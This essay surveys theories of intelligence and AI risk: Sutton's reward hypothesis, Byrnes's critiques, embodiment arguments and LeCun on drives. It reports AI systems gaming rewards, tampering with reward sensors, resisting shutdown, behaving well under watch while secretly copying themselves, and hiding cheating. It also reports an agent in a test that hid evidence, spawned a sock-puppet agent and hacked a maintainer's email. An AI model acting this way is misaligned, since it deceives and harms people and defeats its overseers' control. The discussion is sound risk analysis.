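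Sutton also told Patel that the reward function, the rule that determines the reward, "is arbitrary". A chess program might be rewarded for winning, and a squirrel's reward might have to do with nuts. This comes close to the orthogonality thesis, since the same learning method could serve almost any goal.

### The strong claim

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. This goes much further than the ideas above, which someone could accept as a description of how some machines learn without thinking that they explain intelligence.

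One example from Silver and colleagues is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise its reward, the robot would have to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go, understand conversations well enough to predict messes, and persuade children to make less mess. It would not need a separate goal for each ability. Silver and colleagues did not show how long the robot would take to learn all this, and it would be useless if it took too long.

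Silver and Sutton predict in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. Their passage on where the rewards would come from, which Byrnes (2025) reproduces in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, lists dozens of things that a computer could measure, such as profit, exam results and energy consumption. They write, a little more cautiously than in 2021, that even one such signal "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence".

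### What Sutton thinks language models lack

Sutton has two main complaints about large language models: they have no goals, and they stop learning when people start using them.

When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token (a fragment of text), Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Without a goal, he argued, no reply is better than any other, so a model can't discover during a conversation that it said the wrong thing. Patel objected that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent can only learn from experience how the physical world will respond.

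The complaint about goals has become weaker as companies have changed how they train models. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), companies now use reinforcement learning in about a million practice environments, and on balance use more computing power for it than for the initial training to predict text. The makers of one model, Beam, spent under four weeks on the initial training with 6,144 chips, then four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips of the same type, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much computing. It is hard to see a model trained this way as only a mimic, even if its initial training was mimicry.

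Sutton's complaint about learning has held up better. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, "never change" after release. Javed, his former student, acknowledged a few exceptions, such as the coding company Cursor, which updates some of its models with data from many users at once. But Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

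Sutton and Javed think that learning can never stop because of the "big world hypothesis". The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation. The agent has to keep adjusting that knowledge to whichever part of the world it meets. Sutton calls training on artificial data "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world.

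In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Javed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. They first want to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from one new example damages what a network already knows. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning speed, which the network would also learn, so that most weights would barely move when a new example arrived. He would also have the network keep growing new units with random weights, and use ordinary training to find the useful ones. Javed doubts that engineers could add these methods to an existing model, and expects to train one from scratch. The lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with today's hardware but could be possible in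 five to ten years.

If Oak Lab succeeds, safety testing will become harder, because an agent could pass every test before release and then learn to behave differently. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that he expects open-ended learning to bring severe problems of its own. Sutton has described a similar danger to the AI itself. He told Patel that an agent that absorbed what its copies had learned might also take in "hidden goals" that changed or even destroyed it.

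### Same theory, different conclusions

In a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, Sutton called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", and blamed the dangers of AI on people. He proposed changing the world AIs live in so that they see cooperation as natural. This optimism draws on his theory, since a system that learns from reward will cooperate if cooperation is rewarded. His separate argument that succession to AI is inevitable doesn't depend on reward.

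Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns from reward the way he thinks the brain does, agrees with Silver and Sutton about how researchers will reach AGI. But he thinks the result would be "a bit like a human sociopath", cooperating only while it had something to gain. He argues that an agent with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95% of situations need not cooperate in the other 5%. For example, Europeans could have profited from trading with Native Americans, but found that they could profit more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. Sutton's solution therefore works only if cooperating stays in AIs' interest even when they are much more powerful than people, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that.

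Silver is harder to place because he signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but he also thinks that agents which learn from experience could be safer than today's systems. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, has criticised companies for releasing AI to millions of people without adequate safeguards, which is a complaint about bad engineering rather than a forecast of extinction. But Sutton and Barto do warn in their textbook that agents may find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward.

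Marcus Hutter, who helped Shane Legg devise a reward-based measure of intelligence, also co-wrote one of the bleakest papers on AI risk. A researcher can accept the theory and reach almost any conclusion about risk.

### From reward to catastrophe

The pessimists' argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent pursues whatever its reward function measures.
2. What the reward function measures differs from what people want.
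3. The agent can get more reward by exploiting that difference, or by taking control of the reward itself, than by doing what people want.
4. People cannot stop it.

Plenty of evidence shows a gap between what people measure and what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was rewarded for points in a boat racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the course, but it instead collected points by spinning in circles while on fire.

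Byrnes applies the same reasoning to one of Silver and Sutton's examples, in which a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness" and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to add hours of sleep. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise on pain of death.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that cheating is also quite common when today's models work for a long time on very difficult tasks, and that the models don't make the cheating clear in their results.

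None of this is a catastrophe, because engineers can switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for quite a while. The loop would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat the engineers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while anyone was watching and secretly copy itself elsewhere.

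Even if less capable agents tried this first and got caught, Byrnes argues that engineers would probably train away the warning signs, think they had fixed the problem and carry on. Whether he is right depends on how much engineers would learn from the early failures, which reinforcement learning theory does little to predict.

### When tampering pays

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined how an agent might take control of its own reward in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. During training, the number on the box always matches the number the camera reads, so the agent can't tell which of the two it is rewarded for. It can easily find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number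 in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has discovered how to get the maximum without helping anyone. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would then put more and more resources into making sure nobody interfered with the camera.

In a simple numerical example, an agent runs a greenhouse, and each day a sensor gives it a reward between 0 and 1 for healthy plants. The agent gets 0.8 a day if it gardens honestly. If it tampers with the sensor, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and getting 1 a day forever. If the tampering fails, people switch the agent off and it gets nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a reward of 1 every day has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100.

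| Plan | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Honest gardening | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| Tampering | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Tampering, if there is also a 1% chance each day that people switch the agent off | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |

Tampering is worth more to the agent than honest gardening if people have only one chance to catch it. If they keep even a small chance of switching it off each day, the value of tampering falls from 90 to 45, and honest gardening is worth much more. But an agent that could take away their ability to switch it off would raise the value of tampering back to 90. This is why the pessimists think a harmless-sounding wish for a high number could end in a struggle with people.

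The example depends on several assumptions. The agent must judge plans by the reward it would actually receive, even if that reward came from a broken sensor. It must be capable of tampering and realise that tampering would work before trying it. It must also be patient. If it needed 30 days of preparation and received no reward in the meantime, tampering would be worth only 0.99³⁰ × 90, or about 67, and the agent would keep gardening.

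For tampering to be worthwhile, the penalty for failure must also be small. With a penalty of 100, tampering would be worth 90 − 10 = 80, the same as honest work. Honest work must also leave enough room for a higher reward, because an agent that already earned 0.95 a day from it would have no reason to tamper.

### Does the agent want reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption that agents judge plans by the reward they would bring. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, and need not become something the agent wants. A greenhouse agent that has earned reward only by watering plants might come to want to water plants. Because it has never tampered with the sensor, reward has not strengthened any tendency to do so.

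Byrnes, although a pessimist, gives a good example of this in people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would produce a large reward in the brain. In terms of Sutton's four parts, the value function estimates how good a plan is before any reward arrives, and that estimate can differ from the reward.

Turner's argument is a serious objection to being sure that a capable agent will seize its own reward. It is a much weaker objection to the broader case for pessimism, because an agent that doesn't want reward could still want something else that people never intended. The greenhouse agent, for example, might come to value wet soil and flood the building. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralisation, where the value function matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations.

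An agent like this might also resist correction. Byrnes notes that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values. This is admirable in a person, but an engineer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same. Byrnes thinks a badly chosen reward and a badly learned goal could in theory cancel each other out, but are unlikely to.

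### Rewards that people can adjust

Silver and Sutton instead propose letting people correct the reward over time. A neural network would calculate the reward from the user's goal and measurements of the world. For someone learning Spanish, it might start with exam results. If the user became unhappy, the network would change which measurements counted and by how much. The agent would maximise the reward, while a second process adjusted the reward to maximise the user's satisfaction.

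Silver has applied this to the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world in them. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that feedback is one more thing to measure, and an agent could get better feedback by threatening or manipulating the person who gives it. He pictures the proposal as a system with 100 dials, each setting how much one measurement counts. Adjusting the dials helps only if at least one combination of settings is safe, and Byrnes thinks every combination would reward a sufficiently powerful agent for something terrible.

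A possible compromise is to reward only short-term results, since an agent that cares about nothing beyond the next hour has little reason to take over the world. Byrnes agrees that this might help. But the agent would also lose the ability to make long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's programme.

Byrnes challenges others to write down a reward function and offers to explain how an agent could exploit it. This does not prove that every reward function is dangerous, and he suspects that a safe one exists, because some people are both very capable and kind. Silver and Sutton's sketch, however, does not meet his challenge. Feedback could keep a weak agent on course, but nothing in the sketch would prevent a strong agent from controlling the feedback.

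### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. In Toronto in November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton attributed the risk to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for truly helping people, and said that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

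Christiano's main example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer got in its way. The agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and supported its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. The incident is good evidence that an agent can treat people as obstacles, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted reward, because an agent that only wanted to finish the challenge might have done the same.

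In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip".

In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk over the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If only superintelligence could take over, these figures imply a risk of more than 0.10 / 0.33, or about 30%, given superintelligence. By Patel's account, Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few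 generations of models.

These warnings are about the successors of today's language models, which Sutton thinks capture at most a quarter of intelligence. Christiano's argument depends only on the fact that companies train powerful systems with rewards, so someone who thinks that intelligence is prediction, or that it needs a body, could accept all of it.

### What the theory adds

Sutton's theory supports the claim that a very capable agent could have almost any goal. To get from there to a probability of catastrophe, a researcher must also estimate how likely an agent is to end up with a harmful goal, how likely people are to miss it or fail to correct it, and how likely the agent is to be able to take control. Here are two imaginary researchers who both fully accept the theory:

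| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a harmful goal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| If so, people fail to correct it in time | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| If so, the agent can take control | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Conditional risk | 65% | 3% |

The theory might still move both of them in the same direction. Byrnes thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence that they really are kind, because they learned by imitating people, and most people care about others. An agent that learned only from reward would not inherit that kindness. Someone who switched from expecting AGI to come from imitating human text to expecting it to come from reward alone should therefore become more worried about what AGI would do. The change would have been larger in 2025, when Byrnes was writing, because reinforcement learning now plays a much bigger part in training language models too.

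But the same change of mind could make AGI seem further away. Sutton said in 2025 that superintelligent agents would take several decades, although a year later he thought the kind of mind he wants to build was "within reach". Someone who adopts his theory might, for example, raise their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives by 2050 from 20% to 40%, but lower their estimate of the chance that it arrives by then from 80% to 40%. Their estimate of the total risk would stay at 16%.

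## Intelligence as something that needs a body

An agent that ran entirely inside a computer could satisfy Richard Sutton's theory of intelligence. People who hold the embodiment thesis think such an agent would lack something essential. Some of the best known of them also doubt that AI could threaten humanity, but researchers hold the thesis in at least three forms, and some of these support optimism about AI risk much better than others.

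### Three forms of the thesis

The practical form of this view is that building robots is a good way to make progress in AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for it in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Many robots of the time built a detailed internal picture of a room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks built robots without such a picture, using simple parts that ran in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. These robots got around ordinary offices without supervision.

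Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient, even for studying complete agents in real environments. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheaper. Today's coding agents work in much the kind of environment he had in mind.

Brooks's definitions leave room for such agents. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he calls an agent situated if it responds to the here and now of the world, and embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately change what it senses. A robot that swings its limbs to stop itself spinning after being thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot with a face that holds a conversation is situated but hardly embodied. By extension, the agent that hacked a GitHub maintainer's email was situated even though it had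 no body, because it was responding to what a particular person had just done.

In the grounding version of this view, concepts get their meaning from sensing and acting. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that recognising a chair draws on knowing what it is like to get tired and how a body bends when it sits, and that nobody could write all this out as a list of facts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends a more cautious version in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She calls the idea that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy, citing evidence that the brain's systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and movement, and that everyday language is full of bodily metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea.

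*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which Mitchell argued that intelligence is hard to understand without seeing the brain as part of a body in a particular environment. She does not think that the body contains some extra ingredient of intelligence. Someone could accept her argument and still think that engineers will build a mind without a body, perhaps without understanding it very well.

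The strong form of this view is that a mind requires a living body with needs. Its main defenders are the enactivists, who think minds arise from the way organisms keep themselves alive. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson gives the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium must eat to survive, so the bacterium's needs give its surroundings meaning. Dreyfus came close to this view, since he thought human needs determine what people find relevant.

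The philosopher Lisa Miracchi also argues that reasoning must be embodied, but without relying on the idea that only living things have needs. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), another workshop report, summarises her argument. Miracchi thinks an animal's ability to deal with flies depends on its surroundings as well as its brain. In her view, describing each brain circuit as pure computation, and then adding that its output means "fly" or "ant", therefore leaves out too much.

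### What Brooks and Mitchell think of the danger

Brooks made his fullest case against worrying about AI in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". To succeed, such an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools more capable than people's, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He expected all this to take centuries, and thought researchers would be spectacularly lucky to give AI the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

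Some of his reasons look weaker now. He pointed out that software which labels pictures of cats doesn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, but any current chatbot can explain that they are. In a 2017 interview, reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, he said that the people who call AI an existential threat "don't work in AI", and named Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees. Stuart Russell was already an obvious exception, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have since joined him.

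Brooks has not become more worried. According to *best thing i read this week* (Meriwether-Hocker, 2025), he said in a 2025 interview that people will do fine in a world full of robots and AI. His writing in 2026 is mostly about timing. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he stands by his forecasts that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, or understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does before 2050. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, and technologies reshape the economy only after more than 50 years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks accused him of making the "this time is different mistake".

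He does see dangers in language models, but they come from unreliable products rather than machines taking control. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he called the models "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality". He expects companies to need a lot of extra machinery to keep them "boxed in", and thinks some uses without that machinery will be dangerous.

Mitchell's argument is more ambitious, because it concerns the conditional risk. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that restores the atmosphere to its preindustrial state by getting rid of all the people. Mitchell objects that such stories assume a machine can be superintelligent "without any basic humanlike common sense". She takes research on embodied cognition to suggest that human intelligence is a tightly connected whole that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she doubts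 that these parts can be separated. If she is right, the orthogonality thesis is much less plausible, and a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also understand that people didn't want it to do so.

But a machine could know what people want and not care. Con artists usually understand their victims very well, and many people with bodies, emotions and common sense have started wars. Mitchell's evidence also comes only from humans. It suggests that these abilities occur together in an evolved animal, which is only a weak reason to expect the same of a machine built in a completely different way.

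Mitchell has kept to her position. Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) reports her complaint that people who worry about superintelligence and people who worry about AI's everyday harms hardly talk to each other. But in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

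### Mathematics without a body

Brooks's case for optimism can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. General intelligence needs a body.
2. Today's most capable AI systems have no body, and engineers won't give them good ones soon.
3. Only a machine with general intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

It follows that a catastrophe is far off.

The events of 2026 bear mainly on the first premise. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which would mean that part of the idea came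 from a person with a body. OpenAI denies his account.

OpenAI's second result is about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* makes the job eight times as long. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). With the best possible method, doubling *n* would then make the job only about 2^2.25, or 4.8, times as long. Mathematicians had sought this number for decades, and many had expected it to be 2.

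These results count against the grounding form, at least if it means that every thinker needs a body of its own. The agents proved something new about flowing liquids without having felt water. A defender could reply that the agents learned from text written by people who had, so their concepts were grounded indirectly. That may be true, but it doesn't support the optimist's view, because it would mean that a machine can get its grounding from text and become very capable without a body.

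The results also count against the practical form, since they did not come from research with robots. They don't count against the strong form, because an enactivist can say that the machines that found the proofs were not really thinking. But if machines can find proofs without thinking, the strong form is no reason to feel reassured about what they can do.

Researchers who think intelligence needs a body can fairly say that they never expected mathematics to be the obstacle. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that machines often find difficult mathematics easier than walking down a crowded street. Dreyfus was less cautious and thought computers would have only limited success with chess and with theorems that no mechanical procedure can prove, which he classed together as problems that call for intuition as well as calculation.

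### Easy for people, hard for machines

The best recent evidence for the grounding form comes from tests of vision. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But 73% of all wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects.

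Visual errors were bound to be common, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 58% of the questions included images. But if questions with images produced 73% of the errors, they were still harder, with about twice as many errors per question as those without images.

Two other findings fit the grounding form better. Models and people had trouble with different things. In the 19 categories with enough questions to compare, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. Extra reasoning also did little for vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score for consistently correct answers rose from 55% to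 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models' first attempts at 387 visual tasks with and without an agent loop, which lets a model work in several steps. The loop reduced misjudgements of size and distance by 23%. But models also saw objects overlap in a flat picture and wrongly concluded that they lined up in space, which a person in a real room could check by moving their head. The loop hardly changed the number of these errors (102 without it and 101 with it).

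In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether seeing depends on movement by putting pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its harness pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, while the passengers at first did not. A model that learns to see from stored pictures is a little like the passengers.

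However, models have been getting much better at vision without getting bodies. The table gives the chance that a model answers four versions of a question correctly four times each, for two pairs of successive models that Kelly and colleagues tested at their highest settings:

| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 93% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98% | 90% |
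| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 71% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 83% | 62% |

There were only 51 sets of vision questions, so OpenAI's gain might be partly due to chance, but Anthropic's is too large for that. The gap between mathematics and vision shrank from 19 points to 8 for one company and from 40 to 21 for the other. If perception required a body, one would expect the gap to stay wide until the models had bodies. But answering questions about still pictures is much easier than acting in a cluttered room, so these tests provide little evidence about the half of the grounding form that concerns action.

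### Giving AI a body

Brooks has good reasons to believe the second premise, that engineers won't give AI a good body soon. He began building humanoid robots in 1992, and one of his companies sold thousands of them to factories. In his scorecard for 2026, he predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that today's humanoids run for minutes on a battery, can't get up after a fall, and are unsafe to stand near when they walk. He calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

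But intelligence may not need good hands. People who have never had the use of their hands can be brilliant, and octopuses are clever with bodies very unlike ours. If a machine only needs to move around, sense what happens and learn from it, a driverless taxi already has most of the equipment. Brooks would reply that current training methods ignore the forces and momentum of real bodies, and so turn robots into "apps with legs and arms". That criticism is about how companies train robots, and they could change their methods.

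His point about the slow spread of new technology is also less relevant here than it seems. Engineers can copy a trained neural network as often as they like, whereas what a person learns through their body is lost when they die. Putting a robot in every home may well take decades, but a few thousand robots might be enough to ground a model that then ran on millions of computers.

### Harm without hands

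The third premise, that only general intelligence could be catastrophic, is the weakest. Brooks was writing about malevolent AI, which has to understand people well enough to wish them harm, but Russell's argument requires only a capable machine with the wrong objective. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praises Brooks for correcting myths about the AI of the time, but complains that such debates had become about how people felt about the word "AI" and were neglecting Nick Bostrom's actual claims about superintelligence.

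The abilities experts now worry about do not require a body. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at making long-term plans, concealing what it does, escaping human supervision, getting into the systems that run things in the real world, and keeping people from switching it off. A program could in principle do all of this over the internet. Even Brooks's list of requirements allows for "other tools" in place of hands.

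A program can also get people to do physical tasks for it. Brooks describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo uses an app to pay people around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. He uses the example to show how much human help the cars need, but it also shows that a machine without hands can get a door closed if somebody pays. An AI with access to money could hire people in the same way, and they might not know who had hired them.

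This dependence on people makes an early human extinction less likely, but does much less to prevent a loss of control. Computers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, so an AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running. An AI with any foresight would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, although not necessarily in charge. This argument is about the state of robotics, so someone who thinks that intelligence has nothing to do with bodies can accept it just as easily.

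Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion concerns only when a catastrophe might happen. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a body might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2200. If the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is 20%, the total risk is 1% by 2050 but 18% by 2200. This researcher would look like an optimist in a survey about the next few decades and a pessimist in one about the long run.

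A delay might also lower the conditional risk by giving researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but only if people use the time for that. Calling such worries "an immense waste of time", as the optimist Brooks did in 2014, does not encourage them to do so.

### Hans Moravec and his machine children

The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with Brooks that intelligence depends heavily on perception and movement, but drew a very different conclusion about the future. The two were graduate students at Stanford together in the late 1970s. Moravec worked there on a camera-guided cart that took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped about every metre to compute its next move.

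Experiences like this led him to what is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. In *Mind Children* (1988), he explained it by evolution. Animals have become extremely good at perceiving and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and works only because the older abilities support it. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He also thought that moving around drives the evolution of intelligence. Clams stay put and have simple nervous systems, while their relatives the octopuses hunt and are among the cleverest animals without a backbone.

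Mitchell cites the paradox as a reason to expect slow progress, but Moravec took the importance of the body only as a sign of how much work remained, and he worked out a date. He used his work on robot vision to estimate how much computing would match the human retina, then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a personal computer to reach that speed by around 2030, and robots as intelligent as people to be common within 50 years of his book, or by 2038.

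He was optimistic, but he did not expect people to stay in charge. He thought that intelligent machines would work for humanity for a while and then, like grown-up children, leave to pursue their own interests, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. He compared this to a theory about the origin of life, in which the first organisms used clay crystals to pass on their traits until a better material took over. He thought culture was about to leave biology behind in the same way. He argued that little of value would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers.

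Moravec's hopes depended on rejecting the strong form of the thesis. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a computer simulation, until the person wakes up in a machine. An enactivist would say the operation kills the patient. Moravec could welcome machine descendants partly because he thought what matters about a person is a pattern, which could survive without the living body that produced it.

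He therefore accepted the practical form and most of the grounding form, but he also expected AI to replace humanity and was happy about it. Brooks has nearly the same view of how intelligence works but doesn't expect AI to replace humanity. They disagree about how fast robotics will advance and what a mind is made of, and neither disagreement follows from thinking that perception and movement come first.

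### Believers who worry

Some researchers who emphasize the body's role in intelligence also worry about AI risk. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, has long stressed that a creature's intelligence depends on what its body can sense and do. He built small wheeled robots that learned to avoid obstacles. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) opens by describing a 2050 in which machines rule and people serve them. He later had electrodes implanted in his arm, partly because he thought people might keep up with machines by merging with them.

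Murray Shanahan is a less clear-cut case. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), he argued that thinking is rooted in how the brain guides a body through the world. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), he considered how engineers might give an AI a real or simulated body. He also took the existential risk from superintelligence seriously, without claiming that catastrophe was likely.

Someone who believes the grounding form and expects good robots soon has a particular reason to worry. The robots that gave an AI its common sense could also run its power stations, and the AI would then no longer have a reason to keep people alive. Musk promises humanoid robots and calls AI an existential threat, but it is unclear whether he thinks intelligence needs a body. If believers in embodiment include both worried and relaxed people, it is less surprising that Müller and Bostrom found no relevant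 correlation between favouring embodied systems and people's later answers.

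## Whether intelligence brings goals and a drive to survive

Yann LeCun expects machines to eventually become more intelligent than people, but he doesn't expect them to want power. He thinks the wish to survive and dominate came from evolution, which AI systems never went through. Many people who fear AI agree that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine goals, but they disagree with him about what an intelligent machine would do once somebody gave it a goal.

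### Where drives come from

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose, because these systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct. They think people easily assume that anything intelligent will want to rule because humans descend from primates that used intelligence to gain status and mates. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others without making it want to. They cite female Asian elephants, which cooperate in close groups, and orangutans, which live mostly alone, as intelligent animals without a clear hierarchy.

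The animal examples suggest that a creature can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but an orangutan tries as hard as any other animal to stay alive. The argument that machines would lack a drive to survive therefore rests entirely on machines not having evolved by natural selection, and a machine might acquire a tendency to protect itself in some other way.

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which is almost the same as Stuart Russell's definition. Zador and LeCun also claim that intelligence can serve any goal. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, a main premise of the case for worrying about AI.

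Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he describes intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In people, the neocortex does this. Hawkins thinks it consists of many thousands of small columns, which each learn their own models of objects and together settle what the person is perceiving. Fear, hunger and lust come from older parts of the brain. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins told the podcaster Sam Harris that AI posed a risk but not an existential one, because the machines would get only the equivalent of a neocortex. On this view, a machine's model of the world could be used for good or bad ends, as a street map can, but would not give the machine goals of its own.

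Some medical evidence suggests that intelligence and motivation are separable in people. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had drastically reduced their emotions. They could still reason and solve problems, but they made disastrous decisions and sometimes could not decide at all. A machine in that condition would be safe but not very useful, so companies have a strong reason to give it goals. Hawkins accepts that intelligent machines will need goals and expects engineers to choose them. Safety then depends on how well the engineers choose, and the neocortex's lack of goals does little to make such machines safe.

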